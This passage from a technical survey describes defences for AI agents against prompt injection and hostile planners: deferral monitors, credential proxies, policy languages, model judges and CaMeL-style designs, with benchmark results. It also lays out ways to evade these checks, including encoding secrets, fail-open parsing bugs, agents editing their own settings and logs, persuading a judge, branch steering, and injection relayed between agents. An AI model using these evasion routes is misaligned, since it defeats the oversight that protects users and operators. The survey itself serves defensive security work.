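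Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, built a monitor that can postpone the decision. It works in five steps:

1. **Isolation.** The agent runs unmodified in a small virtual machine. The only ways out are the project's files, the network, and the terminal that carries the user's task and the agent's answer.
2. **Monitoring.** The monitor sits outside the virtual machine, on all three channels. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all reach it as the same kinds of file and network operation.
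3. **Decision.** The monitor refuses whatever an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or web address, come from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data. It defers everything else.
4. **Holding.** Deferred file changes go into a copy that only the agent can use. A deferred request to change something elsewhere waits at a proxy while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. A request that fetches content can't wait, because the agent needs the answer, so the decision comes before the request leaves.
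5. **Resolution.** A person or a separate language model, called the decision oracle, compares the held effects with the user's task and the record of what followed. The monitor then applies the changes or discards them, and tells the agent about any refusal.

In the example, the monitor holds the new script in the copied files. When the agent commits code there, the script tries to send the key, and the policy blocks it. The oracle now has the evidence to discard the script before it reaches the real project.

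The design provides three guarantees:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

These hold even if the agent and its model are fully adversarial. They assume that the three channels are the only ways out, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the model provider doesn't help the attacker. They don't cover escapes from the virtual machine, hidden signalling, or harm done by the text of the agent's answer.

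The guarantees also don't ensure that the monitor releases only the right effects. It recognizes sensitive data by matching text, so a hostile agent could encode a secret to avoid a match. The oracle may read material written by an attacker and be persuaded by it. The damage is limited because the oracle can release only what the policy has deferred and can't overturn a refusal. Against a hostile planner, an operator has to rely mainly on explicit refusals and a short list of permitted destinations.

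Hempel and colleagues tested the system on three sets of simulated office and personal tasks with planted instructions. In AutoDojo, the attacker rewrites the instructions over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, without → with Kairos | Harmless tasks completed, without → with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
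| AutoDojo | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

When the researchers had the monitor refuse every action it would normally defer, attack success on AgentDojo stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. Most of the security therefore came from the policy, and deferral made the system usable. CaMeL, a rival design that fixes its plan in advance, let 0.2% of attacks through but completed only 38.0% of harmless tasks.

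Deferral can make agents less likely to finish tasks that need many steps. On AgentDyn, agents under attack completed 37.1% of their tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it, partly because later steps depended on effects that the monitor was still holding.

The tests simulate their tools in memory, so there was no virtual-machine boundary to guard, and the researchers used an adapter instead. The percentages measure how well the policy and the oracle decide, but they don't test the isolation that the three guarantees depend on.

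In a separate measurement, the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. Calls to the oracle increased token use by 17.7% in normal runs and 33.6% under attack.

### Keeping credentials from the planner

The Kairos prototype leaves the agent's credentials inside the virtual machine. If a hostile agent disguised a credential and sent it out, an accomplice could use it from another computer, where no monitor would intervene. An ordinary API key works for anyone who has it, so a planner with the key can reveal it or use it through an unchecked route.

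Storing the key in a neighbouring program may not be enough. Li and colleagues found that under all three coding agents, a process could read secrets in the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. When they asked the agents to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's did in four. Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time, but this depended on the model's behaviour because nothing enforced the masking.

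Keeping the key outside the agent's environment is safer. Docker's *Credentials*, the documentation for its agent sandboxes, describes a proxy on the host computer. The agent sends its request with a placeholder where the key should be. The proxy intercepts the request, adds the matching key from the host and forwards it. Anthropic recommends the same pattern for Claude Code.

By itself, such a proxy protects the key but doesn't check whether the request should be allowed. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare, acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the agent can still use the proxy. If the proxy adds the bank's key to every request addressed to the bank, it will also authorize a payment to a fraudster. The request therefore has to be approved before the key is added. In Kodathala's design, the gateway checks the user's identity, the action and its parameters, and only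 then retrieves the secret. For the €4,200 invoice, a trusted service would add the bank credential only after the controller had approved the payment.

The proxy must also send the key only to the service it is meant for. If it attached the key to any request, the planner could obtain the key for an attacker by addressing a request to the attacker's server. The system in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) binds each credential to one configured web host. Its tests include requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive and so would expose a misdirected key. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) go further for remote logins. A trusted local program carries out specified actions on the remote machine, so the agent never has a login it could use for something else.

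Withholding credentials also reduces the harm from bypassing the gateway. A request that reaches the bank by another route arrives without the key, and the bank refuses it. Withholding credentials doesn't protect local files that any program on the computer can open, so those still need a check at the operating-system boundary.

### Protecting the controller's rules and records

A planner that can edit the policy can change it to allow actions the check would otherwise block. In their most permissive mode, all three agents that Li and colleagues tested could write to their own settings files, and Gemini CLI could also do so in a stricter mode. The experiment did not show that the products then applied the changes.

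The controller's rules should therefore be stored where the agent has no permission to write. In ActPlane, a privileged process loads the main rules into the kernel before the agent starts. The agent can later restrict itself further but can't remove the original rules. Kodathala puts the policy on a separate computer for which the agent has no credentials, so even full control of the agent's machine doesn't give access to the rules.

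Records need the same protection. Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts, and when a user resumed a saved session, all three products loaded a forged entry as though the user had written it. A false record can mislead an investigator and change what the agent does next. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service in which the program that calls the model runs separately from the sandbox where code executes, and the two are connected by a log that accepts only new entries.

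Many designs also link log entries in a hash chain. Each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the link to everything after it. But someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it from the beginning and recalculate every fingerprint. Kodathala notes that such a rewrite can be detected only if a copy of the latest fingerprint exists somewhere else.

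A log should contain the request that reached the controller as well as the decision. Shaw deliberately broke parts of Oathpost so that they dropped a proposal's parameters before sending it to the controller for a decision. In 97 of 217 cases, the decision stayed the same, and only a comparison of the recorded request with the original revealed the fault. Such a fault is harmless until someone adds a rule about the missing parameter.

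### When the check gives no answer

A controller can crash, lose its connection or receive a proposal it can't read. Shaw found an example in Oathpost's check for coding agents, which couldn't process whole numbers of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more. When a tool call contained one, the check stopped before it consulted the policy. Whether this bug was a nuisance or a security hole depended on whether the system then blocked the action (failing closed) or let it go ahead (failing open).

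When set to fail closed, the system refused the call but recorded no decision. When set to fail open, it returned no verdict, so the call went on to the coding agent's own permission process, and the only trace was a higher count of missing records. Fail open was the default, even for users whose policy was supposed to be enforced. A planner could therefore escape the policy by including one large number in a call. Shaw tested only this part of the system, with a simulated decision service. Whether the call would then run depends on the coding agent.

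Other systems handled failures better. Li and colleagues sent malformed, empty or missing replies to the model-based permission checks in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both tools blocked the action in every case, though only after one to three minutes of retries. In Kairos, the monitor treats any oracle reply it can't interpret as a refusal.

Failing closed lets anyone who can disable the controller stop the agent's work, but for payments or code changes, a delay is usually better than an unchecked action. The service that carries out the action must also fail closed, and not treat a missing response as approval.

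### One central check or a check at every resource

A central controller is attractive because it has one policy, one log and a view of the whole session. Kodathala's gateway is one such controller. Without it, the language models that completed the full test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks in eight scenarios. When calls went through the gateway, no attack succeeded with any of the 15 models. However, the gateway's host also stores the policy, the users' keys and the credentials for other services, and Kodathala says that an attacker who fully compromises the host defeats the design.

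*Agyn* (2026), a platform for running agents, applies protection in several places. Each agent receives its own cryptographic identity when it starts and can reach only the services listed in its policy. Each secret goes only to the container that needs it, usually one running a tool server. An attacker who takes over one tool server therefore cannot see the agent or the other servers.

| What happens | One central check | A check at every resource |
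|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes over a check | The attacker can approve any action and use every key stored there | The attacker controls one resource and its key |
| A check stops working and fails closed | All agents stop | Agents lose access to one resource |
| Someone makes a mistake in a rule | The mistake applies everywhere, and one correction fixes it | The mistake may affect one resource and go unnoticed |

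Separate checks limit the damage only if they are independent. In Agyn, a gateway passes each agent's identity to the services, so a service that relies on that identity still depends on the gateway. Resources that share a key or an update system can also fail together.

The two approaches work well together. The central controller makes the decisions that depend on the whole session, and each resource verifies the execution grant and applies a few limits of its own. These limits have to apply even when the grant is valid, because an attacker who has taken over the controller can sign one. For example, a payment service with its own limit of €10,000 a day would refuse any payment that exceeded it, even if the grant's signature were genuine.

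## Writing the policy that the controller enforces

A daily limit at a payment service is a policy with one rule. The controller for a whole agent needs rules for every action on its list, and someone has to write them precisely enough for a program to apply. Companies already write such rules for employees and ordinary software, and policies for agents build on the same two models.

### Roles, attributes and defaults

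Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as "accounts clerk", and gives each person or program one or more roles. A rule can let every agent with the accounts clerk role call the payment tool. But the rule treats all calls to that tool alike, so it can't distinguish a payment to a known supplier from a payment to a fraudster.

Attribute-based access control uses properties of the requester, the action, the resource and the circumstances. An attribute rule could permit a payment only if the amount is at most $5,000, the supplier is on the register and the account number matches. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* gives examples of a role rule that admits the procurement department and an attribute rule that sets approval limits by employee role. With agents, the danger is usually in a call's parameters, so attribute rules provide most of the protection.

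A policy also needs a convention for proposals that match no rule, and another for rules that conflict. Under default deny, the controller refuses any proposal that no rule permits. Under deny-overrides, it refuses any proposal that a rule prohibits, even if another rule permits it. Suppose one rule lets the agent pay registered suppliers, and another forbids payments to any supplier whose bank details changed in the past week. The controller refuses a payment that matches both. The fraud team can therefore add a prohibition without reading all the permissions, because a new prohibition never allows a proposal that the controller would have refused before.

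Missing information affects permissions and prohibitions in opposite ways. If the register can't confirm a supplier, the permission doesn't apply and the controller refuses the payment. But if nobody recorded a change of bank details, the prohibition doesn't apply and the payment may go through. Palumbo and colleagues show a safer way to write a prohibition. The policy denies a protected call unless an approval is on record, so a missing record blocks the action.

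### Why a daily limit needs a memory

Suppose a company caps its agent's payments at $5,000 each and $8,000 a day. In one day, the agent proposes paying three suppliers $3,000 each. Each payment is under the $5,000 cap. A controller that considers only the current proposal and a fixed set of rules treats the third payment the same as the first, so it allows all three, and the total of $9,000 exceeds the daily cap.

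To enforce the daily cap, the controller has to keep state, meaning a record that its own earlier decisions change. Here the state is one number, the amount already committed that day.

| Proposal | Already committed | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 | Allow |
| Second, $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | Allow |
| Third, $3,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 | Refuse |

Designing the record takes as much care as writing the rule. If the second and third proposals arrive at the same moment, two copies of the controller may each read a total of $3,000, calculate a new total of $6,000 and approve the payment. The controller therefore has to check the total and add the new payment in one indivisible step. It should count a payment as soon as it approves it, and subtract it only if the payment service confirms that it failed. A timeout doesn't confirm failure, because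 the money may have been sent.

The controller should total spending across the company's whole account, because with a separate total for each agent or run, a planner could get around the cap by splitting payments among them. The cap should apply to any 24-hour period rather than to each calendar day, so that an agent can't spend $8,000 just before midnight and another $8,000 just after.

### Three policy languages

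*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. It also determines whether a blocked call stops the agent, goes to the user for a decision, or returns an error message so the agent can try something else. The controller applies prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that matches no rule.

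In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. By the time the agent reads those emails, the policy allows it to read only the 20 most recent and to send Slack messages only to that user. One email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to obey, but the controller blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent then posts the summary.

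Progent's conditions can refer only to the arguments of the current call. A rule can cap each payment at $5,000 but can't refer to the day's total. To enforce a daily limit, the controller would need a new policy after each payment, such as one that lowers the cap to $2,000 after the second $3,000 payment. Ordinary code could make that change reliably, but in Progent a language model writes the updates, and nothing ensures that it will make this change.

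*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from a triggering event, a check and an enforcement. One example rule is triggered by a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the agent's own model reconsider. Reconsidering may catch an honest mistake, but it doesn't protect against a hostile planner because it returns the decision to that planner.

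AgentSpec's checks are ordinary Python functions that can read the earlier steps of the run, so one could add up the run's payments. But AgentSpec allows any action that triggers no rule, so a forgotten rule can let the agent do something dangerous. In Progent, a forgotten rule stops the agent from doing part of its job.

Palumbo and colleagues' monitor uses Datalog, a logic language from database research. Trusted code supplies facts, such as who is asking and what the agent has read, and the rules derive new facts from them, including whether to allow or deny the action. A denial overrides a permission, and each deployment sets its own default. One rule, for a group of agents that research drug side effects, allows a query to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database under these conditions:

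- The request comes from the agent responsible for such queries.
- That agent is working for an authenticated user with the "fda-access" role.
- A supervisor approved the access earlier in the same agent session.

The rule combines a role, an attribute and a piece of history. Datalog rules can also refer to themselves, which lets them follow a chain of any length, such as from an email to the message it draws on to a document. Another of the team's policies blocks a coding agent from publishing its code until security scans have covered every recent edit, so if the agent edits a file after a scan, it has to scan again.

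To enforce the daily cap, a Datalog rule can call an outside function that reads the total. Palumbo and colleagues contrast their monitor with Cedar, Amazon's policy language, which has a formally verified evaluation method. They place Cedar among systems that base decisions on identity, group membership and attributes of the resource. A controller that uses a language like Cedar would have to track the total itself and supply it as an attribute.

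| | Progent | AgentSpec | Palumbo and colleagues' Datalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition can refer to | The call's own arguments | The user's request and the run so far | The call, the people and agents involved, and earlier events |
| If no rule applies | Refuse | Allow | Depends on the deployment |
| To enforce the $8,000 cap | Change the policy after each payment | Write a function that reads a shared total | Supply the total through an outside function |

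### What the languages achieved in tests

The Progent and AgentSpec results are the oldest, from papers that first appeared in spring 2025. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a collection of ten simulated agent scenarios, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped all of them. Newer models resist these attacks better without a defence, so a policy now makes less difference on the same tests. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded with no defence, and 0.5% with Progent.

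Wang and colleagues tested hand-written AgentSpec rules on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as breaking or dropping things. With the rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The team wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the result shows that AgentSpec can express such rules, but not how well they would cover a danger nobody had described.

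Palumbo and colleagues ran their drug-safety agents 15 times without the monitor and counted 40 unauthorized queries. With the monitor, there were none, and the agents still reached the correct answer in all 15 runs. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, mainly because agents had to go back for approval.

They also translated hundreds of lines of airline and retail rules into Datalog and tested three models from late 2025 and early 2026 as customer-service agents. The agents had the same rules in their prompts throughout, so the test measured what enforcement adds to instructions. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Most of the gain came from tasks where the monitor had blocked something, so a refusal with a reason can evidently help an agent correct its mistake. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on airline tasks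 with the monitor than without it.

Speed was not an obstacle. With 32 agents running at once, the monitor's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds.

### Who should write the rules

Administrators know the company's rules but can't predict every task. If an agent occasionally needs to send email, a fixed policy must always permit it, even when the task is only to summarize the inbox. Users know what they want done, but few will write a policy for each request, and approving every call would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A language model can write a policy for each task in seconds, but it may get the policy wrong.

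Shi and colleagues have a model write the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. That policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. But an agent often discovers what it needs only along the way, as in the to-do list example, and the model then has to update the policy after reading material that an attacker may have written.

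They deal with this by checking whether each policy change would allow any new calls. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning it allows nothing the old one refused. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If such a call exists, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. A manipulated model can therefore propose a policy that newly permits sending email, but the policy won't take effect without approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

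The 1.0% result doesn't test this safeguard, because in that run the system approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead Progent's updates to relax the rules, which can happen when approval is automatic. Refusing all expansions let fewer attacks through, and none got through when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. But a tired reviewer may start approving expansions without checking them carefully.

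When several people write rules, the policy also needs an order of authority, which Trident provides with a fixed top-level policy. Progent lets a company place permanent rules above those for the current task, and the first layer with a matching rule decides. Company-wide prohibitions and permissions are therefore both final, and a stricter rule for one task can't withdraw a company-wide permission. Because deny-overrides applies only within each layer, administrators should keep the permissions in the top layer few and narrow.

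### How often models get the rules wrong

Wang and colleagues measured the errors in rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024. They gave it a description of each agent, three sample rules and in most cases some examples of dangerous behaviour, then tested its rules on new cases. The rules caught 87.3% of risky programs and kept a simulated car from breaking traffic law in five of eight situations. For a household robot, the rules had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, which means they were nearly always right when they intervened but missed 29% of the dangers. (A table in the same paper gives 95.6% as the share of dangers caught, which would contradict the recall figure.) Newer models would probably do better.

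Reading a model's rules to check them is slow but can be systematic. When a model translates written requirements into Datalog, Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement has a formal rule, to catch omissions, and that every formal rule comes from a requirement, to catch rules the model invented. Software can then search the rules for contradictions and redundancies. If the original text was ambiguous, someone has to settle what it meant before the controller can enforce it.

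Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, add a mathematical check. Their method has four steps:

1. **Describe each proposal in fixed terms.** Software converts a proposal and its context into records that can take only a few values, such as whether the task permits this tool or whether an approval is pending.
2. **Draft the rules.** A language model writes rules about these records, using tool descriptions, harmless tasks and earlier failures.
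3. **Search for counterexamples.** A solver looks for a case in which the rules would break a safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules.
4. **Confirm and freeze.** When no counterexample remains, administrators confirm the rules, which then stay fixed while the agent runs.

In the third step, the solver tries to satisfy

∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

where r is a combination of record values, v is a decision, P stands for the rules and A for the safety requirement. In words, the formula asks for a possible situation and a decision that follow the rules but violate the requirement. The number of situations is finite, so a failed search proves that none exists. For the daily cap, ordinary code could set a record to "within total" or "over total", and the requirement would be that the controller never allows a payment marked "over total".

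The proof covers only the stated requirements, and it assumes that the records are accurate. Ordinary code calculates some of the records, but a language model uses the context to fill in others, including the record of where a parameter came from. If hidden text in an invoice caused the model to record the user as the source of the fraudster's account number, the verified rules could approve the payment.

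In the main tests, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds with human review. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent.

| Test | Measure | No defence | ActGov | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo | Harmless tasks completed | 87.8% | 75.5% | 81.6% |
| AgentDyn | Successful attacks | 8.6% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | Harmless tasks completed | 76.7% | 60.0% | 21.7% |

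ActGov had an advantage in this comparison because it had refined its rules on half of each benchmark's pairs of tasks and attacks, while Progent writes a new policy for each request. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules from one benchmark to the other, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of harmless tasks on AgentDyn and 22.4% on AgentDojo. Without human review, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed also varied with the model that wrote the rules, from 28.3% to 53.3%, while attack success never exceeded 0.7%.

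AgentSpec allows actions by default, so when models wrote incomplete rules for it, dangerous actions got through. ActGov blocks anything outside the task's permissions, so the models' mistakes mostly stopped legitimate work. Companies that let a model write policy should therefore deny actions by default, because users soon notice when an agent can't do its job, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

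### A model as the judge

In these systems, a model may write the rules or supply some facts, but ordinary code normally makes the decision. With Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, a language model makes the decision instead. Administrators write rules in plain English, and the model applies them without translating them into a policy language.

When an agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway outside the agent sends the judge the call, the rules, the user's request, the conversation and the list of tools. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and complies with the rules. If the call fails either check, the gateway replaces it with an explanation before the response reaches the agent.

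*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. The agent's only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's financial controller and blocks one to an outside investor. Then the agent reads a document containing a hidden instruction to delete a folder of drafts. The rule doesn't mention deletion, but the judge blocks it because the user never asked for it.

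The last case is the best argument for a judge. The agent can delete drafts and the parameters are valid, so a fixed policy would stop the deletion only if someone had anticipated it or written a narrow policy for that task. A judge can compare the action with the request in ways that a list of attributes can't capture. Compliance staff can also write and change the judge's rules without a programmer.

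Deterministic rules have two advantages over a judge. They give the same answer every time, and a solver can search them for gaps. Google warns that its judge's verdicts may vary and recommends a dry run, in which the judge records verdicts without enforcing them. The judge does not check streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece.

A user can also persuade a judge to allow an action. In an example from Google Cloud's *Best practices*, a rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation now documents an approval, even though the only evidence is the user's own claim. A deterministic controller could look for the approval in a record that only managers can write.

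The daily payment cap has the same weakness. The judge's input is the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. If the third $3,000 payment came up in a new conversation, that input would contain no evidence of the first two unless another system supplied the total.

Google recommends writing rules with exact limits and actual parameter names, such as a rule that caps a server's running time at 72 hours, and avoiding words like "reasonable". A language such as Progent's could express most rules that follow this advice, and ordinary code would apply them more reliably than the judge. The judge is most useful for comparing an action with the user's request.

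*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways of applying a policy: logic rules, hand-written code with risk scores, and a language model. All three received the same structured facts about each action and judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of actions and about whether a tool behaves as declared. In this small test, a complete policy mattered more than the method of applying it. But the language model read prepared facts rather than a conversation, so the test didn't measure how easily an attacker could persuade it.

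The two approaches can work together if the judge can only refuse actions. Google presents its judge as an addition to ordinary permissions, and according to Google Cloud, the same gateway also enforces fixed allow and deny policies. An action then has to pass both, so an attacker who fools the judge still can't do anything the fixed rules forbid. For the payments, ordinary code would enforce the two caps and the supplier register, and the judge could refuse a payment that met those rules but that nobody had requested.

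### Rules about uncertain facts

A deterministic rule needs facts that are true or false, but some facts come from tools that are sometimes wrong. In the earlier example of a message that draws on two possibly confidential ones, a cut-off of 0.5 for each fact hid a combined risk of up to 0.70. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead keep the probabilities and apply a single cut-off to the risk that the whole action breaks the policy.

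The first step is to measure how often each tool fails. Suppose a redaction tool, which removes personal data from documents, makes no mistakes in 200 trials. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, so the controller uses the upper limit given by a standard statistical formula, which is about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

Next, the monitor follows the uncertain facts through Datalog rules to the proposed action. If an agent wants to email 20 redacted documents, the policy is broken if the tool failed on any of them. The total risk depends on how the failures are related:

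- If the tool always fails on all the documents or none, the risk is at most 1.5%.
- If the failures are independent, it is at most about 26%.
- If no two failures ever occur together, it can reach about 30%.

Without evidence about how the failures are related, the monitor has to assume the worst case. With a cut-off of 10%, it would refuse the email even though each document is very probably safe. An engineer could test the tool more thoroughly to lower the limit on its failure rate, or send fewer documents at a time. However, a monitor that tracks the whole run would count the earlier batches too.

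Calculating the exact worst-case risk means considering every combination of true and false facts, and 20 uncertain facts have more than a million combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks the facts only individually and in pairs. Its estimate is never lower than the true worst case, so any action it places at or below the cut-off would also pass the exact calculation. The estimate can be too high, so the controller may refuse some actions that the exact calculation would have allowed.

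The guarantee assumes that an attacker can't change how often the tools fail. This is reasonable for a tool that handles only the company's own files, but doubtful for a classifier that reads incoming invoices. A fraudster can keep rewriting an invoice until the classifier makes a mistake, so the failure rate measured on ordinary invoices is not an upper limit.

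## Keeping untrusted text from steering the plan

A controller can apply every rule correctly and still carry out an attacker's choice. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bills in the inbox, and one email contains hidden text telling it to pay a registered supplier $3,000 that nobody owes. The account number matches the register and the day's total stays under the cap, so the payment satisfies every rule. The rules define which payments are acceptable but don't check whether the user or an attacker chose them.

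A stricter policy helps only when the task needs no payments at all, so since 2023 researchers have tried to control which text reaches the planner. The action-selector pattern keeps everything the agent reads from reaching the planner, so it suits few tasks. Other designs let some information through and differ mainly in how they do so.

### One model to plan and another to read

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two language models. One, the planner, takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text that an outsider may have written. The other, the reader, handles that text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

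If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planner first proposes fetching the email. The controller stores it as $VAR1 and gives the planner only that name. The planner then asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller runs the reader on the real text and stores the result as $VAR2, which the planner proposes showing to the user. Hidden text in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the planner delete the inbox.

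Willison allowed one exception. If the reader sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and pass that answer to the planner. Later designs use this exception heavily.

Willison called the overall solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found a security gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner chooses the right steps, but the reader extracts the address, and hidden text in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address. The document then goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed. A design therefore has to protect the values that go into each action as well as the choice of actions.

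### CaMeL: a program that tracks where values came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap. Willison explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) with an example request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. Before anything opens the email, the planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the reader extract an address, and sends the reminder to that address.

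An interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value depends on. The email is untrusted, so the address taken from it is too. The policy always allows fetching email but allows sending it only to a trusted recipient. If the address isn't already on a trusted list, the system can ask the user.

Later testing confirms that CaMeL stops attacks but also keeps the agent from completing many tasks. In June 2026, *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks from the Kairos tests. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 31.0% of tasks under attack and 29.9% without one. The protection depends on the whole design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a gate that kept CaMeL's policy idea but not its interpreter or reader, and attacks succeeded about as often as before.

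A program fixed in advance can still contain choices. If its instruction is "click Install when the page offers an update, otherwise close the window", the page's author influences which happens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots, calls this branch steering. An attacker draws a fake button, and the agent follows a dangerous path already in its program. A defence called COBRA, from *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), limits in advance which web requests and tool calls each branch may make. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases in four published benchmarks.

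CaMeL's guarantee also does not carry over from one agent to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, a database reader and a message sender. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database reader kept to their programs, but the coordinator copied the summary into its instruction to the message sender. The message sender's planner treats its instructions as coming from its user, so it added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

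These agents ran without any policy on tool calls. A rule that recipients must be trusted might not have helped, since the messaging agent would have treated the attacker's address as if its user had written it. Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy is to send instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and none with the remedy. An attack is therefore unlikely to exploit this gap by chance, but a designer who connects several protected agents can't assume that the whole system is protected.

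### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES at Microsoft. Its planner chooses one step at a time, as ordinary agents do, and every piece of data carries an information-flow label with two parts. One part records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. New data takes the combined label of everything that went into it:

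ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here z is derived from x and y, and ⊔ gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Combining trusted and untrusted data produces untrusted data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The controller checks these labels against two rules. An action with real consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. A policy can require one rule or both, depending on the tool.

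The first rule would soon leave an ordinary agent unable to act, because once the planner reads one untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, as in Willison's pattern, and leaves trusted results visible to the planner. The planner can also ask the reader a question and require an answer of a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

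For example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The reader gives the planner a yes or no answer. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, and the planner proposes an event with those details. The emails' influence on the plan is limited to that one-bit answer. A sender can still choose the date and participants, so the policy has to specify whether a calendar event may use an untrusted date.

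Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in May 2025 with GPT-4o. They reported 152 successful attacks against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with the rules off, and none against either with the rules on. Under the rules, FIDES's variables helped it complete 47.6% of Slack tasks, compared with 20.0% for the basic agent. Without the rules, the basic agent completed 93.3%. The basic agent did better than FIDES on travel tasks under the rules, because many of the tools for those tasks are allowed to run on untrusted data.

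The researchers labelled a field untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it would have to label its own data more cautiously, which would block more tasks. The labels also track data but not decisions. If an agent emails a supplier only when a secret report is favourable, the supplier learns something about the report just by receiving the email. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would block almost any outgoing action after the agent had read a secret.

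In November 2026, *Trident* compared these systems on AgentDojo. The table shows results under attack, with every request for approval granted.

| Defence | GPT-4.1: tasks completed | GPT-4.1: attacks that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 34.1% | 86.8% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 0.0% |
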